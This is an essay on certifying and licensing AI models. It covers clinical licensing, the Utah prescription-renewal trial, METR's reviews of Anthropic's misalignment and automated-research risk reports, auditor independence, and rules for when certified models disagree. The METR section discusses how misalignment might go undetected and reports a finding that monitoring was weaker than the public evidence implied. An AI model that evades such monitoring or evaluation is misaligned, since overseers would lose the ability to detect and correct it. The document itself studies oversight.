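Device review suits a program that performs one task on one kind of scan better than it suits a language model that can discuss any symptom and recommend any drug. Some health-policy researchers have therefore proposed licensing clinical AI in roughly the way American states license doctors. A model would have to pass an examination and then practise under supervision before receiving a licence for a defined range of work. It would have to renew the licence periodically on the evidence of its results, and would lose it if it harmed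 patients.

In January 2026, Utah began a small trial of something similar, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone, and the trial excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Renewal is easier than diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

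A supervised period of 250 cases can detect common errors but would probably miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error in 1% of renewals, it would have about an 8% chance of making none in 250. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 78%. Reviewers would also miss some errors, so the chance of detecting none is higher than these figures. A licence based on such a trial would therefore need someone to keep checking a random sample of renewals long after the doctors had stopped reviewing every one.

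Critics of the comparison with doctors can point out that a model may pass the examination and then fail at a task that any doctor who passed could do. Supporters can reply that the licence should cover only tasks on which testers have examined the model. But the narrower the licence, the more it resembles the device review it was meant to improve on.

The threat of losing a licence makes doctors more careful, but a model has no career to protect. Withdrawing a model's certificate would still protect patients, and the lost sales would give the developer a reason to be careful. The harder problem is that suspending a model might remove it from thousands of clinics at once, whereas suspending a doctor removes one person from one practice. A regulator with no replacement ready would be under pressure to leave a faulty model in use.

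It would be unclear whether states had the authority to license a model that prescribes drugs. The federal government regulates medical devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine, and such a model does not fit neatly into either category. Renewing a licence every few years would also be too slow for a product that its developer replaces every few months, so the licence would have to specify which changes require a new examination.

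### Why the authority behind a certificate matters

Few patients would read the evidence for any of these certificates, and Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that they don't need to. It is usually a bank, a hospital or an employer that decides to use an AI model on people, often without their knowledge, and nobody could assess every such model separately. People's trust therefore depends on whether they think somebody competent has the power to stop bad models.

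Knowles and Richards draw on sociological work about how people trust institutions. Patients trust a stranger in a white coat because they assume that a hospital employs only qualified doctors and that someone punishes those who break the rules. For AI to have similar backing, regulators would have to define "trustworthy" in terms that auditors can check. Regulators would also need the legal power to enforce their decisions, and the public would need to see them use it. Knowles and Richards suggest that auditors build a body of past decisions, like case law, so that they treat similar models alike.

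On this view, explaining a model's inner workings to the public would not increase trust and might reduce it, because it would imply that individuals have to work out for themselves which models are safe, which is the regulator's job. Certification would help if it involved a genuine audit, but having many companies certify themselves would do harm.

Withdrawal matters because, if a certifier has never withdrawn a certificate, the public cannot tell whether every model was good or nobody was checking. But a regulator that punished a few offenders in public while relying on worthless tests might reassure people just as well as a good one, so the public's confidence is no evidence that certification works.

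The argument is also weaker for people who need to contest a particular decision. The 40-year-old in Rudin's example, whose file lists four offences instead of three, may be the only person who knows the file is wrong. An auditor would not find that mistake by examining the model. Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to challenge AI, including through lawsuits, but people can do so only if they know which facts the model used. A regulator could require institutions to show people those facts without also requiring an explanation of how the model used them.

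Knowles and Richards say a model should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to relevant experts how it reaches that decision, so they would not extend a regulator's approval to every opaque model. Ross disagrees. The case for regulatory authority does not settle the dispute, because an auditor with full legal power to approve a model still has to choose whether to examine its reasoning or its results.

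### What METR learned about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The reviews show what outsiders can learn under different terms of access, although they are not certificates and concern catastrophic risks rather than the accuracy of predictions.

Even a reviewer who mostly works from a company's own report can find mistakes in it. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that a staff survey used as evidence had counted a missing response as a negative one, and it also objected to the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests. It would probably have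 disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

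That is a much weaker assurance than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because it is weak, the assurance does not carry over to a stronger successor. The reviewers also described their review as relatively lightweight, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, that version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

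Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. The terms for later work are different. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

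The first results under high access came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside body published a less comfortable conclusion, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

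Readers cannot check that conclusion. According to METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different view.

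More access therefore let METR learn more, but it left the public relying more on METR's word. The public is in the position Hardwig described, of having reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for their conclusions. This is enough only if METR is competent and independent.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants might force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. He adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

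Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's freedom from a veto answers part of his criticism, and METR has published disagreements with the company, which is evidence that it has not simply deferred. But his point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas METR has access only as long as Anthropic agrees to it. METR also has no power to take a model off the market, though it can warn the public about one.

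### Payment, updates and a new profession

An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's cooperation to do its work, so it is not fully independent. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and gave METR ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

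Where companies do pay, the greatest danger is that they can choose who examines them. Suppose five auditors each have a 90% chance of rejecting a particular bad model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who approaches only one has a 10% chance of getting the model passed, but a developer who can try all five in turn has a 41% chance. Illinois's rule that the fee may not depend on the result would not prevent this, because the auditors in this example are making honest mistakes.

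To keep developers from choosing lenient auditors, a regulator could assign auditors itself, or make developers register each audit before it starts and disclose every result. The FDA avoids this problem because companies pay it a fee whatever it decides and cannot take a rejected device to a rival agency.

Reviews can also lag behind model updates. METR published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research almost four months after the date of the models it covered. An annual audit can fall even further behind. The FDA allows a developer to submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly allows changes that the developer specified at the first assessment. These provisions work for planned adjustments, such as retraining on images from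 a new scanner, but not for replacing one language model with another whose abilities nobody can list in advance.

Few people are qualified to do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the delay until 2028 as time to build the auditing expertise that Illinois's law will need. Access cannot make up for a lack of skill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

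A regulator could test assessors before trusting them with real models. Medical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose contents are known only to the body testing them. In the same way, an assessor could receive twenty models, ten of them with planted faults, and report which ones are sound. An assessor who found nine of the ten faults and raised one false alarm would have a track record that did not depend on anyone's reputation. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be only a minimum qualification, but it would provide some evidence of competence in a profession too new to have a long history.

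### When two certified models conflict

None of the general schemes has a rule for when two certified models disagree. An ISO certificate or an Illinois audit concerns one organisation, and a European or American device review concerns one product. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override a high-risk system, but it does not specify which of two systems to override. ClinGen's rule is to choose one tool in advance, but it applies only to genetic variants.

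Certifying models one at a time leaves this gap because the clinic's way of using them is not any developer's product. Knowles and Richards observe that a system can be untrustworthy even if a component works. Here the components are the five certified fertility models, and the system is the clinic's whole procedure, including what it does when the models disagree. A certifier would have to approve that procedure too.

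The procedure would first have to define what counts as a conflict. The models must be predicting the same thing. If one gives a 50% chance of a positive pregnancy test and another gives a 35% chance of a live birth, both can be right. The difference must also matter to the decision. Suppose a clinic recommends a different treatment when the chance of success is below 40%. Forecasts of 90% and 60% would lead to the same advice, while forecasts of 41% and 39% would lead to different advice despite being only two points apart. The procedure might therefore count a conflict only when the recommendations differ and the forecasts are at least ten percentage points apart.

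The clinic would also need a rule for when to run a second model. If doctors ran one only when they disliked the first answer, they would be choosing between models after seeing the results, which is what ClinGen's rule prevents. The clinic should run both models for every patient, for a random sample, or for a group defined in advance.

Suppose two models give yes-or-no predictions and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Among 1,000 patients, both models will be right about 810 times, both will be wrong about ten times, and they will disagree about 180 times. Always following one model chosen in advance gives about 900 correct decisions. If the clinic instead sends the 180 disputed cases to a doctor who decides 70% of them correctly, the total rises to about 936. If the doctor decides only half correctly, the total stays at about 900. A certifier should therefore measure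 how well people do on disputed cases, which may be unusually hard, before it requires a referral. The rule would still need to name a default model for cases in which no doctor is available in time.

Disputed cases are also the most useful ones for deciding which model is better, provided someone collects them. If one model is right in 60% of disputes, a certifier would need about 190 disputes with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A clinic with 20 disputes a year would take more than nine years to collect them. Fifty such clinics reporting to one certifier would need about ten weeks, plus the time for outcomes to become known. The certifier would also have to allow for treatments that clinics cancelled because of a forecast, since no one will learn how those treatments would have turned out.

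A model that loses most disputes should not automatically lose its certificate. If the standard allows errors in 5% of cases, and one model errs in 2% while another errs in 4%, the second will lose most of their disputes but still meet the standard. The certifier could recommend the first as the default and keep the second as a check. The certifier should withdraw a certificate when a model falls below the standard it was certified against, or when its errors are concentrated in a group of patients the certificate covers.

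Certifiers should not penalize a model merely for disagreeing with other models. If models lost their certificates for contradicting the leading model, developers would have a reason to train their own models to imitate it. The models would then rarely disagree, and their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

Finally, the rule must cover what happens when the certifier suspends the default model. Every clinic that uses it has to receive the notice, stop relying on that version and know what to do with patients who are waiting for a decision. A clinic that already runs a second certified model on every patient can switch to it at once, but it loses the check that the two models provided on each other.
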